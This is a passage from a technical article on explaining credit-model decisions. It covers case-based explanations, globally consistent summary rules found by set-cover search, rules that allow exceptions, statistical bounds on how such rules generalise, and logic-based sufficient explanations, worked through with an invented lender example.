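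Local methods calculate separate weights for each person. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, proposed one for predictions such as whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. As Keane and Kenny describe it, the method alters the person's features many times, runs the black box on each altered version, fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as weights. LIME, the better-known post-hoc method, took a similar approach about a decade later. The evidence that local weights find better cases is mixed. A Korean group found them markedly better than global ones, but a later comparison by Kenny and Keane found that LIME's weights were not appreciably better.

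Kenny and Keane's own method also uses the hidden layer. It multiplies each internal value by the strength of its connection to the predicted class and measures the distance between these contributions, so values with little effect on the prediction have little effect on the distance. Keane and colleagues say that the resulting neighbours have the same prediction as the new case and similar important features. That must often be true, but comparing contributions alone can't guarantee it. In the lender's additive model, the distance between contributions is the distance in points, and P6 and P3 are close neighbours by that measure but have opposite decisions.

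### Models that decide by comparing cases

All these methods use past cases to explain a decision that the model reached in some other way. The invented lender would still refuse Ana if it deleted every past file. Dodge concludes that case-based explanations are sound only for models that work by nearest neighbours or something similar, and that using them elsewhere gives people a false idea of the model. His argument is strong against an explanation such as "we refused you because we refused P1", but weaker against "we refused P1, who has fewer risk points than you", which is true and is not presented as a description of the calculation.

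A nearest-neighbour model calculates its decision directly from past cases. Suppose the lender dropped its points table and decided by a majority vote of the three past applicants who share the most features with the new one. Ana's three would be P1, P6 and P8, and she would be refused by two votes to one. A filter that left P8 out of her explanation would then misreport how the lender decided, whereas with the points table it would only make the explanation selective.

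Other models learn which cases to compare a new input with. The Bayesian case model, by Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah, sorts the data into clusters. It represents each cluster by one real case, called its prototype, and the features that matter most in that cluster. Prototype networks compare a new input with a set of learned examples and calculate the prediction from the similarities. Keane and Kenny note that the builders of such networks mainly wanted to avoid post-hoc explanation.

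The cases given to explain these models' decisions are always the ones the models used, so the explanations are faithful, but they may still be unclear. A prototype network measures similarity between internal values, so an applicant could learn that she resembles prototype 12 but not in what way. A Bayesian case model is easier to follow because it also lists the features that define each cluster.

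### Which cases shaped the model

Past cases can also affect a decision because the model learned from them. Methods that trace training influence estimate how the output for one person would change if a particular training case had been given more or less weight. The cases they select may not be similar to that person. P1 is still similar to Ana even if managers wrote the lender's points table by hand and no past applicant influenced it.

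For a linear model, the formula shows why similarity is only part of the answer. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, use a version in which the influence of training case i on the result for x is proportional to

φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(xᵢ) · eᵢ.

Here φ(x) is the list of internal values for x, H is a matrix that adjusts for how these values vary together across the data, and eᵢ is the model's error on case i. The first part measures a kind of similarity, and the formula multiplies it by the error. A past applicant identical to Ana therefore has no influence by this measure if the model fits that case perfectly, while a less similar applicant whose outcome the model predicted badly may have a lot. The measure is useful to a lender looking for mistakes in its data, because a wrongly recorded default can produce a large error, but it is a poor way to show Ana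 how the lender treated people like her.

### Splitting a network's decision among its training cases

Yan and colleagues try to connect the two ideas by dividing a neural network's decision into one contribution from each training case. Their paper, published in July 2026, starts from a network that gives every possible action a score S(x, a) and chooses the action with the highest. They freeze the last hidden layer and fit a linear model from its values to the results rᵢ(a) that action a would have brought in each training case. The prediction of a linear model fitted in this way is always a weighted sum of the results it learned from:

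Q̂(x, a) = Σ αᵢ(x)·rᵢ(a).

The weight αᵢ(x) depends on how the internal values of x relate to those of case i, and is the same for every action. Case i supports action a over action b if the product αᵢ(x)(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)) is positive, and b over a if it is negative.

The sum is exact for the fitted model Q̂, not for the network, and would be just as exact if the internal values were random. A certificate connects the sum to the network. Let ε be the largest difference between S and Q̂ over all actions for this input. If the winning action leads the runner-up by more than 2ε in the fitted model, the network must choose the same action. The factor is 2 because the fitted score could be too high by ε for the winner and too low by ε for its rival.

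One of their examples concerns bids in an electricity market:

| Bid | Network's score | Fitted score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.908 | 14.062 | 0.154 |
| Medium | 7.353 | 6.068 | 1.285 |
| High | −2.357 | −2.596 | 0.239 |

The fitted margin is 14.062 − 6.068 = 7.994. This exceeds 2 × 1.285 = 2.570, so the certificate holds and both models choose the low bid.

The certificate is of limited use because calculating ε requires the network's scores for the input, which already show which action the network chose. One could therefore check directly whether the two models' choices match. On a dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients, the certificate covered 79.9 per cent of test cases, while the two models agreed on 95.3 per cent. The certificate does show that the agreement was not narrow, but not that the network used the cases in the way the weights suggest.

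The clients in the credit test were real, but the researchers constructed the results of the three actions (reduce, maintain and increase) from their own risk score. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can follow a network trained on those constructed results, not whether it explains a bank's decisions.

The bidding example also shows how displaying only a few cases can mislead. Yan and colleagues list three cases that support the low bid over the medium one and three that oppose it. The supporting contributions add up to 0.343 and the opposing ones to −1.047. Together the six cases favour the medium bid by 0.705, so a reader who saw only them would expect the model to choose it. The model chose the low bid by a wide margin because the other 13,426 training cases, each contributing only a little, add up to 8.698 in its favour.

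Even the full sum is hard to read as an account of precedents. The researchers want to interpret it through case-based decision theory, in which a person judges an action by its results in past cases, weighting each case by its relevance. Relevance cannot be negative, but all 250 bidding inputs they examined had some negative weights, and on average 44 per cent of the weights were negative. Good results in a case with a negative weight count against an action. Replacing the negative weights with zero would make the sum easier to interpret, but the only guaranteed limit on the resulting error is very loose, typically 54 times the winning margin.

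The most heavily weighted cases can also change while the scores hardly change. In a controlled test, the fitted scores explained 98 per cent of the variation in the network's scores a quarter of the way through training, but only about 21 of the 30 most heavily weighted cases were the same as at the end. So two versions of a model with nearly identical decisions could give an applicant noticeably different lists of cases.

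Yan and colleagues also removed the ten strongest supporting cases and refitted the linear model. The margin fell by about 0.2 per cent, an effect they could not distinguish from zero or from the effect of removing random cases. So removing a case with a large contribution would not necessarily have changed the decision. They also compared the decomposition and influence scores with a reference built from similarity and results. The decomposition had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, and influence scores had a correlation of −0.02. But the reference has the same form as the decomposition, so the comparison mainly confirms that influence scores measure something else.

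### The people in the table

Each row that a lender shows an applicant comes from another person's credit file. Removing the name may not be enough to protect that person because, as Dodge points out, a combination of ordinary details can still identify someone indirectly. Someone who knew that a colleague had opened his first account 150 months ago and last missed a payment 11 months ago might recognise case 1479, and would learn that the model had predicted he would default. FICO had anonymised its challenge data, but the table still shows exact values.

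A tool that accepts any input creates a further risk. Chen and colleagues let users enter all 23 features and see similar cases. If a lender offered this for its own customers' files, someone could keep changing the inputs and collect new customer records each time.

Printing ranges instead of exact values would help, as long as enough people share each combination. "High credit use and short credit history, refuse" has a support of 1, so anyone who recognises the description as P1's knows that the lender refused him. Requiring a minimum support protects people like P1, but then applicants with unusual circumstances get no similar cases.

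With a readable model, the lender can often use a hypothetical applicant instead of real past ones. It can tell Ana that an applicant with her history and inquiries but ordinary credit use would score 3 and get the loan. She would learn nothing more from P8's four features, and the lender needs only its points table to tell her this, even if it has deleted the old files. But a hypothetical applicant is no evidence that the lender has ever followed the table in practice. Somebody has to check real decisions for that, though it could be an auditor with access to all the files instead of an applicant with five of them.

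## Short rules that no past case contradicts

To select similar cases for an applicant, the FICO entry first needs a rule that covers her and that no past case contradicts. For example, the rule Chen and colleagues give for 700 predicted defaulters has cut-offs of 63 for the External Risk Estimate and 73 for the use of revolving credit.

Anyone with the data can check this rule by looking up the 700 people. Finding the rule is harder, because most combinations of features and cut-offs also cover somebody with the opposite prediction. In their 2019 preprint, Rudin and Shaposhnik show that the search is a form of set cover, the standard computing problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list.

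### Excluding everyone who got the loan

Ana's rule can only use conditions that are true of her. Each condition excludes the past applicants who don't meet it, and a globally consistent rule has to exclude everyone the lender approved. Before P8 applies, those people are P3, P5 and P7.

| Condition true of Ana | Approved applicants it excludes | Refused applicants who meet it |
|---|---|---|
| High credit use | P5, P7 | P1, P2, P6 |
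| Short credit history | P3, P5, P7 | P1, P4 |
| No recent delinquency | P5 | P1, P6 |
| Many inquiries | P3, P7 | P6 |
| Rents her home | P3, P5, P7 | P1, P4 |

None of the three approved applicants has a short credit history, so the rule "short credit history, refuse" needs only one condition, the fewest possible. Its support is 2. A rule based on high credit use needs a second condition, because P3 was approved with high credit use. Adding "many inquiries" excludes P3, but the resulting rule is longer and its support is only 1.

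To let a computer do the search, write bₚ = 1 if the rule includes condition p and bₚ = 0 if it doesn't. Let δᵢₚ be 1 if past applicant i meets condition p, and 0 otherwise. The shortest rule is the solution to an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ bₚ, subject to Σ bₚ(1 − δᵢₚ) ≥ 1 for every past applicant i who got the opposite decision.

The sums run over the conditions that are true of the person. For P3, the constraint is b(short history) + b(many inquiries) + b(rents) ≥ 1, so the rule must include at least one of the three conditions that P3 fails.

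A consistent rule always exists if every value on the applicant's form can serve as a condition. A rule that lists all her values covers only people whose forms are identical to hers, and the model gives identical forms the same decision. There may be no consistent rule if the conditions use coarser ranges than the model does, because two people in the same ranges may then get different decisions.

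Finding the shortest rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Rudin and Shaposhnik prove this by turning any set-cover problem into a search for a rule. They create one past case for each item to be covered and one condition for each set. An item's case fails a set's condition exactly when the set contains the item. The applicant meets every condition, and all the past cases have the opposite decision. The shortest rule then gives the smallest cover, so a fast method for finding the shortest rule would also solve set cover quickly.

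A common shortcut is to keep adding whichever condition excludes the most remaining cases. Rudin and Shaposhnik bound the error of this method by the logarithm of the number of features, but the standard guarantee depends on the number of cases to exclude. With 5,000 such cases, it allows a rule about nine times as long as the shortest one. The method usually does much better, but the guarantee alone is of little use to someone who wants a rule of two or three conditions.

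A rule with no unnecessary conditions is easy to find. We can start with everything that is true of Ana and drop conditions one at a time, as long as the rule stays consistent. If we drop renting first, then short history, then the clean payment record, we are left with high credit use and many inquiries. We can't drop either, because the rule would cover P5 without high credit use and P3 without many inquiries. The rule is therefore irreducible, but it is twice as long as the shortest one.

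### Why the rule is only a summary

In the table, "rents her home" excludes the same people as "short credit history" and has the same support. The integer program ranks them equally, so the lender could tell Ana either "short credit history, refuse" or "rents, refuse". The problem gets worse after P8 is approved with a short history. P8 doesn't rent, so "rents, refuse" is now the only consistent rule with a single condition, and a search for the shortest rule would always return it.

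The method cannot detect the problem because it uses only the past applicants' features and the model's decision for each of them, not the model itself. It therefore works on any black box, but the rule cannot show which features the model used. This is why Rudin and Shaposhnik call the rule a summary.

Rudin and Shaposhnik give an example from data on reoffending, where race is correlated with age and criminal history. A rule based on race could therefore describe the predictions of a model that has no information about race. They say the news organisation ProPublica mistook this kind of correlation for the use of race when it accused the COMPAS risk score of bias. Their criticism is only partly fair, because much of ProPublica's case concerned unequal error rates between black and white defendants, which a model can have without using race.

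A lender with a readable model can prevent the renting problem by restricting the search to conditions on features that earn points. But this doesn't make the summary an explanation. Before P8 applies, the search could still return "Short credit history, refuse" for Ana, although a short history earns only 2 of the 4 points needed for a refusal.

### Rules that cover more people

The shortest rule may cover hardly anyone besides the applicant. Rudin and Shaposhnik therefore have a second version of the program, which also rewards support. It adds a variable rᵢ for each past applicant who got the same decision, equal to 1 if the rule covers that person:

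maximise wₛ Σ rᵢ − w_c Σ bₚ, subject to

- Σ bₚ(1 − δᵢₚ) ≥ 1 for everyone with the opposite decision;
- Σ bₚ(1 − δᵢₚ) ≤ M(1 − rᵢ) for everyone with the same decision;
- Σ bₚ ≤ the maximum number of conditions.

The second constraint lets the program count a person only if he fails none of the chosen conditions. M is a number large enough to switch the constraint off when rᵢ = 0, and the number of available conditions will do. The weights wₛ and w_c set the exchange rate between support and length. With wₛ = 1 and w_c = 10, the lender would give up ten supporting cases to save one condition. (The preprint gives these two weights the wrong way round.)

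Maximising support does not change Ana's result, since no consistent rule for her covers more than two past applicants. But it produces an odd rule for P2, who has high credit use and a recent delinquency. His rule must include the delinquency, because nothing else separates him from P3. To exclude P5 as well, it can include either high credit use or few inquiries. "High credit use and recent delinquency, refuse" covers only P2, while "recent delinquency and few inquiries, refuse" also covers P4, so the program chooses the second. P2 then reads that the lender refuses people with few inquiries, although having few inquiries helped him.

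The rule with more support is less reliable here. High credit use and a delinquency together always add up to at least 5 points, but an applicant with a delinquency and no other risk feature has 2 points and gets the loan.

The lender can avoid such rules by allowing only conditions that raise the risk. A consistent rule will still exist, because anyone with all of P2's risk features would have at least as many points as P2, and the lender would refuse them too. Every approved applicant must therefore lack at least one of those features. The same restriction would work for the FICO features whose direction the model fixes in advance. The rule for the 700 people already has this form, because a low External Risk Estimate and heavy credit use both indicate a higher risk of default.

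### Choosing the cut-offs

When features are yes-or-no, finding a rule only requires choosing which conditions to include. Most credit data are numeric, so a rule also needs cut-offs, and even two features could have thousands of possible combinations of cut-offs.

Rudin and Shaposhnik show that finding a rule with the fewest conditions doesn't require trying different cut-offs. Suppose a consistent rule covers people whose accounts are at most 60 months old on average, and the applicant's average is 48. Lowering the cut-off to 48 still covers her and adds nobody new, so the rule stays consistent and has the same number of conditions. The search can therefore set every cut-off to the applicant's own value and choose only the features, which makes the problem the same as with yes-or-no features.

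This gives the narrowest rule on those features, so a second step widens it. In an example adapted from theirs, an applicant has values of 20 and 30 on two features. The first step returns "at least 20 and at least 30", with a support of 100. Widening changes this to "at least 15 and at least 22" and raises the support to 150. Each change moves one cut-off to the next value in the data, and widening stops wherever it would let in a case with the opposite decision.

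The order of the moves matters because widening one range can leave less room to widen the other. The method therefore uses dynamic programming, which works out the best result from each combination of cut-offs by comparing its support with the best result after one more move:

J(τ) = the larger of support(τ) and the best J(τ′) one step wider, or −∞ if the rule with cut-offs τ is inconsistent.

The rule is like a box around the applicant that contains only people with the same decision. The box is open on some sides because the rule sets no limit on most features. The full procedure finds several boxes with the fewest sides, expands each one and keeps the one that contains the most people. It never tries a longer rule at this stage, even if one more condition would greatly increase the support.

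The preprint uses the name OptConsistentRule for the optimisation problem, and Chen and colleagues use it in their 2021 lending paper for the method that produces the summary-explanations in their display. When no adequate rule exists, the display shows a message saying so. The message is informative because a loan officer might want to review the case of an applicant who fits no short, well-supported pattern. Rudin and Shaposhnik also recommend human judgement for people whose cases are hard to summarise.

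Dropping a condition from a consistent rule can make it inconsistent. The lending paper describes 594 other past applicants with an average account age below 48 months, all of whom the model predicted would default. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule with the same support that also requires an External Risk Estimate of at most 63. If that is the original rule, the shorter version probably covers more than 594 people, and the model may have predicted repayment for some of them.

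### Length and support on the FICO data

Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on 9,871 of the home-equity records. They trained several common kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, on 75 per cent of the data. The models had similar accuracy but often disagreed about individual people, so they were a reasonable test of whether the method depends on the choice of model. The experiment produced 394,940 summary-explanations and took about two weeks on three machines.

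They tested the yes-or-no version first, after cutting the features into ranges by hand. For each person they found the fewest possible conditions, then maximised support with that number as the limit, and again with the limit raised by one and by two. The rules had fewer than three conditions on average and covered 778 people. Each condition added to the limit raised the average support by about 300.

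A longer rule can cover more people than a shorter one. Adding a condition to an existing rule can only exclude people, but a higher limit on the number of conditions allows a different rule altogether. Three loose conditions can exclude the same opposite cases as two strict ones, and may leave more people covered.

The version with free cut-offs produced shorter rules with higher support than the yes-or-no version. Its rules had 2.14 conditions on average, and 95 per cent had three or fewer. Their average support was 1,020, and each took less than 30 seconds to find. The yes-or-no version needed a one-minute time limit for its support-maximising step, so cutting the features into ranges beforehand seems to have made the problem harder to solve and the rules worse. According to the 2023 journal abstract by Rudin and Shaposhnik, the method produces sparse rules in seconds.

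Support varies widely around the average. A tenth of the rules with free cut-offs covered 29 people or fewer, and one in twenty covered 13 or fewer. A rule that covers 13 past applicants is still consistent, but it gives much less reason to think that the model follows a general pattern. Applicants near the boundary between the two predictions probably get such rules most often, because there is less room for a box around them.

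Longer rules can help these applicants. In the lending paper, Chen and colleagues relaxed the length limit in steps, which raised the average from 2.9 conditions to 3.6 and then 4.4. The share of cases with a support below 10 fell from 4.7 per cent to 1.2 and then 0.2. Most of the benefit comes from the first step, and only a few applicants need longer rules, so a lender could raise the limit only for those whose rule has too little support.

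#### A test on other kinds of data

Similar rules are usually short outside credit too, but they cover few cases. In *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026) trained random forests on 35 public datasets and explained ten predictions from each. They compared exact shortest rules with those from several other methods, including their own, CovAXp. The results below are for the 322 cases that every method finished. "Coverage" is the average share of cases with the same prediction that a rule applies to.

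| Method | Average conditions | Coverage | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest consistent rule | 2.36 | 10% | 1.36 s | 216 s |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 13% | 0.11 s | 1.07 s |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 5% | 0.15 s | 2.1 s |
| Anchors | 4.16 | 26% | 62 s | 600 s |

CovAXp prefers conditions that exclude many cases with the opposite decision, and gives some weight to conditions that many cases with the same decision meet. This probably explains why its rules cover slightly more people than the shortest rules do. FastAXp only makes sure that no condition is unnecessary, like the procedure that left Ana with high credit use and many inquiries. Anchors, an older and widely used method, produces rules that cover the most cases but doesn't guarantee consistency. On average, 3 per cent of the cases its rules covered had a different prediction.

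The coverage figures are probably low partly because the researchers cut each feature into ranges and required a past case to fall in the same range as the person. Someone with an even riskier value would not match. Rudin and Shaposhnik's conditions have only one cut-off each, so they can include everyone beyond it. Another likely reason is that the rules in the first row were chosen only for length, not for support.

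Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues treat the search as a hitting-set problem. For each opposite case, they list the conditions it fails, and the rule must contain at least one condition from every list. They relate this approach to logical analysis of data, a field that dates to the 1980s. Rudin and Shaposhnik believed they were the first to require global consistency of an explanation. They may be right, but the underlying search problem is older.

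### Allowing some exceptions

A simple rule that describes hundreds of refusals can be ruled out because it also covers a single approved applicant. Peng and colleagues therefore allow a few exceptions. A rule is q-consistent if at least a fraction q of the past cases it covers got the same decision as the current applicant. Global consistency is the special case q = 1.

With q = 0.75, the lender could tell Ana that it refused three of the four past applicants with high credit use. This rule has a support of 4, twice that of "short credit history, refuse", and it includes the feature that earns the most points. It also reveals an exception, P3, whom Ana could ask the lender about. But q cannot be too low. The lender refused four of its seven past applicants, or 57 per cent, so with q = 0.5 the rule with the most support would have no conditions.

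To find such rules, the integer program needs a variable rᵢ for people with the opposite decision as well. Each of them must now either fail a condition or count as an exception. One further constraint limits the exceptions:

Σ (aᵢ − q) rᵢ ≥ 0,

where aᵢ is 1 for people with the same decision as the applicant and 0 for everyone else. Each supporting case adds 1 − q to the sum and each exception subtracts q. With q = 0.85, every three exceptions need at least 17 supporting cases.

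CovAXp can also relax consistency, but it limits a rule's exceptions as a share of all cases with the opposite decision, not as a share of the people the rule covers. If there are 5,000 opposite cases and the rule must exclude 96 per cent of them, it may still cover 200. If it also covers 300 people with the same decision as the applicant, only 60 per cent of the people it covers share that decision, and this is the percentage an applicant reading the rule would want to know.

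#### Solving many small problems

The relaxed program is too slow for large datasets, so Peng and colleagues replace it with many small ones. They first score each condition that is true of the applicant. The score is the number of people meeting the condition who got the same decision as the applicant, minus the number meeting it who got the opposite decision. For Ana, high credit use, short history and renting each score 2, while many inquiries and a clean payment record each score 0.

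The method then creates 40 small problems, each with 100 random past cases and a quarter of the conditions, favoring conditions with higher scores. For each problem, it finds a strictly consistent rule with the most support, then tests that rule on the whole dataset. A rule with no exceptions among 100 cases will usually have some among 10,000, so the exceptions come from the sampling, not from the relaxed program.

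Peng and colleagues ran each method 40 times on FICO data, with a limit of four conditions and a target of q = 0.85.

| Method | Support, 1,000 cases | Consistency | Time | Support, 10,000 cases | Consistency | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, fewest conditions | 3.5 | 1 | 0.06 s | 5.2 | 1 | 1.2 s |
| Strict, most support | 30 | 1 | 101 s | 22 | 1 | 31 min |
| Relaxed, exact | 156 | 0.85 | 40 min | none | none | over 2 hours |
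| Sampling, equal chances | 85 | 0.74 | 5.1 s | 898 | 0.76 | 5.1 s |
| Sampling, weighted | 128 | 0.84 | 3.8 s | 962 | 0.77 | 3.7 s |

Weighted sampling is fast, and on 1,000 cases it comes close to the exact method. On 10,000 cases, its rules cover far more people than the strict ones, but their consistency is 0.77, which is below the target and means that nearly one in four of the people covered is an exception. At that size, sampling with equal chances gives almost the same result. Peng and colleagues suggest using more than 100 cases in each small problem as the dataset grows, which would improve the rules but take longer.

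The journal version, *An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025), replaces the fixed consistency target with a search for rules above 80 per cent, then above 75, and so on. For one applicant, a strict rule covered 88 people, while the relaxed one covered 2,114 with a consistency of 82 per cent, which leaves about 380 exceptions. The paper presents this as acceptable for credit, but no applicants were asked whether they would find the larger rule more convincing.

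The slow exact methods may not be necessary for rules this short. The journal version suggests cutting each numerical feature at a few points, such as its quartiles. With three cut-offs on each of 23 features, at most 69 conditions would be true of any applicant, so there would be about 920,000 possible rules with up to four conditions. A program could test all of them. The search is hard in the worst case because the number of possible rules grows very fast when their length is unlimited.

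#### Predictions or outcomes

The strict rules in these experiments cover about 22 people, while Rudin and Shaposhnik report an average of 1,020 on the same data. Part of the difference arises because Peng and colleagues use a geometric mean, which gives large values much less weight. For two rules that cover 10 and 2,000 people, the ordinary average is 1,005, but theirs is about 147.

The larger reason may be that Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules describe a model's predictions, while Peng and colleagues' rules seem to describe who actually defaulted. Peng and colleagues don't mention training a model for their experiments. The journal version of their paper says that the method works from the dataset without referring to any specific model, and it describes the label in the data as the person's repayment status. However, the examples in both papers say that the model "predicts" default.

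Outcomes are much harder to summarise without exceptions than a model's predictions. A model can predict default for everyone in a high-risk group, but some of those people will repay. A larger group is more likely to include such a person, which would explain why the support of strict rules fell from 30 to 22 when the dataset grew tenfold. A lender that only wants to summarise its model therefore has less reason to allow exceptions than these results suggest.

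A rule about outcomes, such as "82 per cent of the people who fit Ana's description defaulted", can still support the lender's judgement that such applicants are risky, but it doesn't show how the lender treats them. A notice could give both the share the model refused and the share who defaulted, as long as it labels each figure.

### Rules for confident predictions

Whether a rule is consistent also depends on the cut-off for refusal. If the invented lender raised its cut-off from 4 points to 5, P4 and P6 would get their loans. P4 has a short credit history, so the rule "short credit history, refuse" would no longer be consistent, even though no applicant's points had changed.

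Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, avoid choosing a cut-off by ranking all N cases from the lowest predicted probability to the highest. A rule's Average Black-Box Ranking (ABBR) is the average rank of the cases it covers, divided by N. In their example, a rule covers the cases ranked 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20 out of 20, so the average rank is 16.6 and the ABBR is 0.83.

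The ABBR is the rule's consistency averaged over every possible cut-off. A case with rank 14 out of 20 counts as a positive prediction at 14 of the 20 cut-offs, so it contributes 14/20. The ABBR is the average of these contributions over the covered cases. For the loan data, we rank P1 to P7 by points and give tied applicants their average rank. "Short credit history" has an ABBR of 0.79, and "high credit use" has 0.71 because P3 lowers its average.

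This measure suits an analyst who wants to know which people a model scores as most risky. It suits Ana less well, because the lender used a particular cut-off and she wants to know why she did not meet it. Because ABBR is an average, a rule that covers many people with very high scores can also have a high ABBR even if it covers some who got the loan.

Yao and colleagues also allow descriptions that a single rule cannot express. A rule list covers anyone who satisfies at least one of several rules, and a checklist covers anyone who meets at least t out of K conditions, such as three out of four risk factors for diabetes. Their method searches for either type by building a pool of promising rules or conditions, starting from a greedy choice and then making random swaps. The user sets in advance the length of the description and the share of people it should cover.

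On six datasets from areas including healthcare, criminal justice and finance, rule lists with at most five rules had an ABBR within 7.4 per cent of the maximum. The maximum comes from taking the highest-ranked people, whether or not any short description fits them. Checklists did slightly worse, but Yao and colleagues consider them easier to understand.

Checklists suit a points table because a checklist is itself a points table in which every condition earns one point. For the invented lender, the checklist "at least two of high credit use, short credit history and recent delinquency" covers Ana and three of the four past applicants the lender refused, and its ABBR is 0.83. Any two of these features make at least 4 points, so the checklist also guarantees a refusal, unlike the rule "short credit history, refuse". The only past refusal it misses is P6, whose second risk feature was many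 inquiries.

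## Whether a rule also holds for new applicants

P8 got a loan despite a short credit history, which contradicts the rule "short credit history, refuse", but anyone with the points table could have found the flaw earlier. Eight of the sixteen possible combinations of the four scoring features include a short history, and the lender approves two of them: a short history alone (2 points) and a short history with many inquiries (3 points). None of P1 to P7 happened to have either combination.

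With P8 in the record, no single condition on a scoring feature separates Ana from everyone who got a loan. The sparsest rules for her are now "high credit use and short history, refuse" and "high credit use and many inquiries, refuse". Both are also sufficient, since they guarantee at least 5 and 4 points respectively. It is hard to tell from the past record that these rules cannot fail, because each has a support of only 1, while the rule that failed had a support of 2.

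### What a clean record shows

Suppose a lender writes down a rule before looking at its data, then finds n past applicants who fit the rule, all refused. If the true share of exceptions among people who fit the rule is p, the chance that n randomly drawn people include no exception is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

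Except when n is very small, this is roughly 3/n.

| Support, with no exceptions | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 700 | 0.43% |
| 1,020 | 0.29% |

The FICO entry's rule that covers 700 people looks very safe by this measure, and Ana's old rule was close to worthless as a forecast. But the formula assumes that the rule was chosen before the data were seen, and the set-cover search uses the data to choose the rule. Suppose 1,000 candidate rules each cover ten people and have a true exception rate of 40 per cent. The chance that a given rule shows no exceptions is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so about six of the 1,000 will show none by luck. A search for consistent rules returns one of those six, and the formula then puts its exception rate at no more than 26 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

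Peng and colleagues' rules had no exceptions in samples of 100 cases but many in the full data. Rudin and Shaposhnik's widening step probably adds to this problem, because it can extend a rule right up to a known exception.

One correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of candidate rules. Three cut-offs per FICO feature allow roughly 920,000 rules. With that many, the bound for a support of 700 rises from 0.43 to 2.4 per cent, which is still useful, but the bound for a support of 10 rises to 81 per cent. The lender has to fix the list of candidate rules in advance, and allowing any cut-off would make the list far longer.

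A simpler fix is to test the rule on held-out cases. The lender searches for a rule in one part of its records and counts the exceptions in the other. The original formula applies to the second part because the rule was chosen before anyone looked at it. If the rule covers 300 held-out people without an exception, the bound is 1 per cent. With one exception, the equivalent bound is about 1.6 per cent. If the result is bad, the lender can't try other rules on the same held-out cases until one passes, because the formula doesn't apply to a rule found by searching those cases.

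Held-out cases are easy to get when the rule describes the model's decisions, because the lender only has to run new forms, such as last week's applications, through the model. Testing a rule about who defaults means waiting two years to see who repays. Such a rule also has to rely on statistics alone, because two people with identical forms can repay differently, so no condition on the form can guarantee the outcome.

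All these bounds assume that future applicants come from the same population as past ones. Suppose that only 1 in 100 applicants with a short credit history has neither high credit use nor a recent delinquency. The rule "short credit history, refuse" then has an exception rate of 1 per cent. If the lender then starts advertising to students, and half of its short-history applicants now have neither problem, the rate rises to 50 per cent even though the points table hasn't changed. The rule "high credit use and short history, refuse" has an exception rate of zero whoever applies.

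### Proving that no exception can exist

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call a set of conditions a prime-implicant explanation if it is sufficient and none of the conditions can be dropped. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, call the same thing an abductive explanation. The weak abductive explanation of Amgoud and colleagues, taken over all possible inputs, is the same except that it may include unnecessary conditions.

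Ana's decision has exactly two explanations based on her four scoring features: high credit use with short history, and high credit use with many inquiries. A decision can have many more. Shih and colleagues use the example of a university that admits students based on work experience, grades, an entrance exam and whether they are applying for the first time. A student with all four in her favour has three explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, exam and first application; or grades, exam and first application. Each guarantees admission whatever the values of the other features, so a student who sees only one could wrongly conclude that the omitted features did not matter.

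We can check a rule against sixteen profiles by listing them all. But with 23 features of five ranges each, a rule that fixes two features leaves about 480 trillion combinations of the other 21, which is too many to list. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore translate the model into constraints and use a solver, a program that either finds values that meet all the constraints or proves that none exist. The solver searches for an input that satisfies the rule but gets the opposite decision from the model. If no such input exists, the rule is sufficient.

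To find an explanation, the method drops the applicant's conditions one at a time, as in the previous section, but uses the solver instead of the past record to check whether the rule still holds. When we try to drop Ana's high credit use, the solver finds a possible applicant with 3 points who gets the loan, so the condition stays. Her short history and clean payment record can both be dropped, because the remaining conditions still guarantee 4 points. Many inquiries must stay, because high credit use alone gives only 3. If we had tried to drop inquiries before history, we would have got the other explanation. One pass is enough, because a condition that had to stay earlier must still stay after others are dropped. This follows because adding conditions to a sufficient rule never makes it insufficient.

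For a neural network, the constraints have to describe every neuron. Ignatiev and colleagues use neurons that output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive, and zero otherwise. They write the sum as y − s, where y is the output and neither number may be negative, and add a yes-or-no variable that forces either y or s to be zero. Each neuron gives the solver one more either-or choice, so 20 neurons allow about a million combinations.

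#### Models that are easy to check

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of this field, lists model types for which an algorithm can compute one explanation in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the model. These include decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers, whose output can move in only one direction as a given feature rises.

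The check can be easy when the model is monotonic. We set every feature that the rule leaves out to its most favourable value and run the model once. If the model refuses even that applicant, it refuses everyone the rule covers. The same method works for the FICO entry's two-layer model, because more points on any feature can never lower the final risk. We give each omitted feature the fewest points it can earn and calculate a single probability. For a decision tree, we check that the rule conflicts with every path that leads to the opposite decision.

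In a points table, even the shortest explanation is easy to find. Ana scored 6 and the cut-off is 4, so she has 2 points to spare. We leave out features in order of how many points she could lose if they changed, starting with the smallest loss. Her clean payment record could lose her nothing, and inquiries could lose her 1 point. Leaving out history as well would raise the possible loss to 3, so the shortest explanation is high credit use and short history. For models in general, finding the shortest explanation can take exponentially many solver calls.

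These checks can also be useful for readable models. The survey gives a decision tree in which the path to one decision tests five features, although two of them are enough to guarantee the result. This redundancy can grow without limit as features are added, so a lender that explains a decision by copying the path through its tree could give an applicant several reasons that made no difference.

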